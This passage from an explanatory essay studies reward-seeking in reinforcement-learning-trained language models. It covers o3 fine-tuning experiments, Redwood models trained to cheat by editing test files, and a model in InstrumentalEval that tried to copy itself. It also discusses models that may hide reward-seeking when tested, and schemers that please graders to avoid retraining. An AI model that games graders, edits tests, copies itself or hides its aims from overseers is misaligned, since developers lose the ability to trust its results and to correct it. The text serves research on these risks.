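The late version mentioned what it had learned from the documents more often than the early one. Among the longest chains of thought on the ten tasks added to the original four, the share that did so rose from about 1% to 11%. A model can't follow a grader's preference that it never recalls, so better recall could widen the gap even if the model's aims stayed the same.

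Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled a preference correctly. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% for every pair that included the grader. This helps but is not decisive, because on each of the ten added tasks the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early version's responses, and those few may be unusual. The gap also grew when they compared chains of thought of similar length.

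To check the method on models with known aims, the researchers trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three kinds of task, it suggested that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, so the training may have been too weak to reverse this.

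On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking directly, the early and late versions behaved similarly, reasoning about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acting to please them in 39% to 42%. This is slight evidence against growth in reward-seeking, although a model that recognizes such a test may hide the tendency. The evidence for growth therefore comes mainly from the fine-tuning method, which was applied to one training run and mostly to short tasks.

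### Other models

Redwood Research supplied two models it had trained to cheat on programming tasks by editing the test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, and from 2 points to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so learning to cheat seems to have made these models more responsive to graders in general.

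In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a researcher writing as vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 result on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo may not have become more reward-seeking, perhaps because its training was different or less extensive. But Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their fine-tuning method to work, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set-up. The growth in reward-seeking is therefore evidence about o3, but not yet about outcome training in general.

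Anthropic found that reward-seeking can depend heavily on context. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a Claude model on the worst-designed tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated freely on graded tasks, but it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet unless the prompt said it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible.

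Newer models cheat less in at least one set of tests. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from security company Gray Swan, which found reward hacking in 0.8% of cases for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These results are encouraging about cheating but don't show what the models aim for, because a reward-seeker that expects graders to penalize cheating would also avoid cheating.

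The o3 results fit Turner's description of how reward works more closely than they fit his forecast. They don't suggest that reward became a goal just because OpenAI used it in training. The model's beliefs about the grader already had some influence on its choices early in the run, and training seems to have strengthened that influence, much as it strengthened backtracking in models that already backtracked. But the late version's choices depended heavily on what it thought its grader wanted, which is close to what Turner thought unlikely. He could fairly answer that trying to satisfy a grader in coding tasks is still far from valuing reward above everything else.

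### How a trait spreads during training

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies such changes with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology for how selection changes the average of a trait. Suppose a share $p$ of responses have some trait. Let $\bar R_1$ be the average reward of responses with the trait and $\bar R_0$ the average without it. The selection pressure on the trait is the covariance between having it and the reward,

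$$\operatorname{Cov}(z, R) = p(1-p)(\bar R_1 - \bar R_0),$$

where $z$ is 1 for a response with the trait and 0 otherwise. In the checking example this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.027, the same as the gradient.

A trait can spread without improving the score. Suppose the model writes "I" in 80% of the responses where it checks its work and 20% of those where it doesn't. The word has no effect on accuracy, but its covariance with the score is 0.016, so it becomes more common as checking does. In the paper's simulation, reward depended only on the quality of an action. A separate trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated. The trait could not change if no action displayed it. Reward-seeking could likewise spread partly because it accompanies useful habits, such as reading a task's tests carefully.

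Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies, such as reward-seeking, that work across many environments.

Suppose that training makes 100 updates, each in one environment, and that each update multiplies the weight of any strategy rewarded in that environment by 1.1. Suppose also that each environment has a trick that works only there, while reward-seeking works in every environment but starts out 1,000 times rarer than each trick.

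| Environments | Updates in each | Growth of a local trick | Growth of reward-seeking | Reward-seeking relative to a local trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 13,781 | 13,781 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 50 | 117 | 13,781 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 25 | 10.8 | 13,781 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.6 | 13,781 | 5.3 |

The total amount of training is the same in every row. As the environments become more varied, each local trick gets a smaller share of the reinforcement, while reward-seeking is still reinforced in all of them. The calculation assumes that reward-seeking earns as much reward as the local trick and that what a model learns in one environment carries over fully to the others. Reward-seeking has less of an advantage if the model often misjudges what the grader rewards, or if doing the task also works in every environment.

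*Physics of RL* found a similar effect in an earlier toy model, where enough variety could make reward-seeking dominate even if it started very rare. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines how the traits a model starts with affect what training amplifies.

The prediction about variety comes from the mathematics. Apollo Research and its co-authors tested the framework on several training set-ups and models, which is evidence that it tracks how traits change. The o3 experiment followed a single run and did not compare varied training with narrow training, so it doesn't test the prediction. A direct test would train copies of one model for the same length of time on different numbers of environments, then measure how far each copy sides with the grader.

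### Instrumental goals

A reward-seeker might also develop instrumental goals, safety researchers' term for things that help it earn reward, such as resources or protection from shutdown. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as o1, pursue these goals more than models trained on human feedback do. They expected so, because direct training rewards results however a model gets them. They built a set of test scenarios called InstrumentalEval and reported, for example, that a model told to make money tried to copy itself.

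This design is weaker than the o3 experiment for finding out what reinforcement learning does. Models like o1 differ from the comparison models in their data, safety training and many other ways, and training on human feedback is usually a form of reinforcement learning too. Højmark and colleagues compared versions of o3 from one training run, which removes most of those differences.

A model that copies itself in a test scenario might be pursuing the goal in the prompt, such as making money, or writing what it expects an AI in such a story to do. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by varying whether copying helps with the goal. If the model still tried to copy itself when copying was useless, it would be harder to explain the behaviour as a way to make money.

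### How far ahead a reward-seeker looks

In the promise task, the reward comes at the end of the same episode. A model pursuing only a high score on the current task would have enough reason to break its promise, so the result isn't evidence of a goal beyond the episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines the classic reward-seeker as a model that pursues high reward on the current episode.

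The shorter horizon makes such a model less dangerous in some ways. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that copies of a reward-seeker don't share a goal, since each seeks reward only for its own actions, and that developers could satisfy many such models with few resources. It argues that they are at first easier to defend against than schemers, but that vastly superhuman ones could still take control from people.

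The o3 results don't rule out longer-term goals either. In these tests, a schemer trying to avoid retraining would make the same choices as a model that wanted the score for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking.

Their method could help distinguish the two. Researchers could teach two copies of a model that the grader rewards the same behaviour, but teach one that developers will use the scores to retrain it and the other that they will only store them. A model that wants a high score now should behave the same either way, while one protecting a later goal has a reason to please the grader only if the scores lead to retraining. Teaching the belief through documents would also reduce the problem, raised by Carlsmith, that a model may not believe what an experimenter tells it, but would not remove it, since more capable models may notice that someone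 has altered their beliefs.
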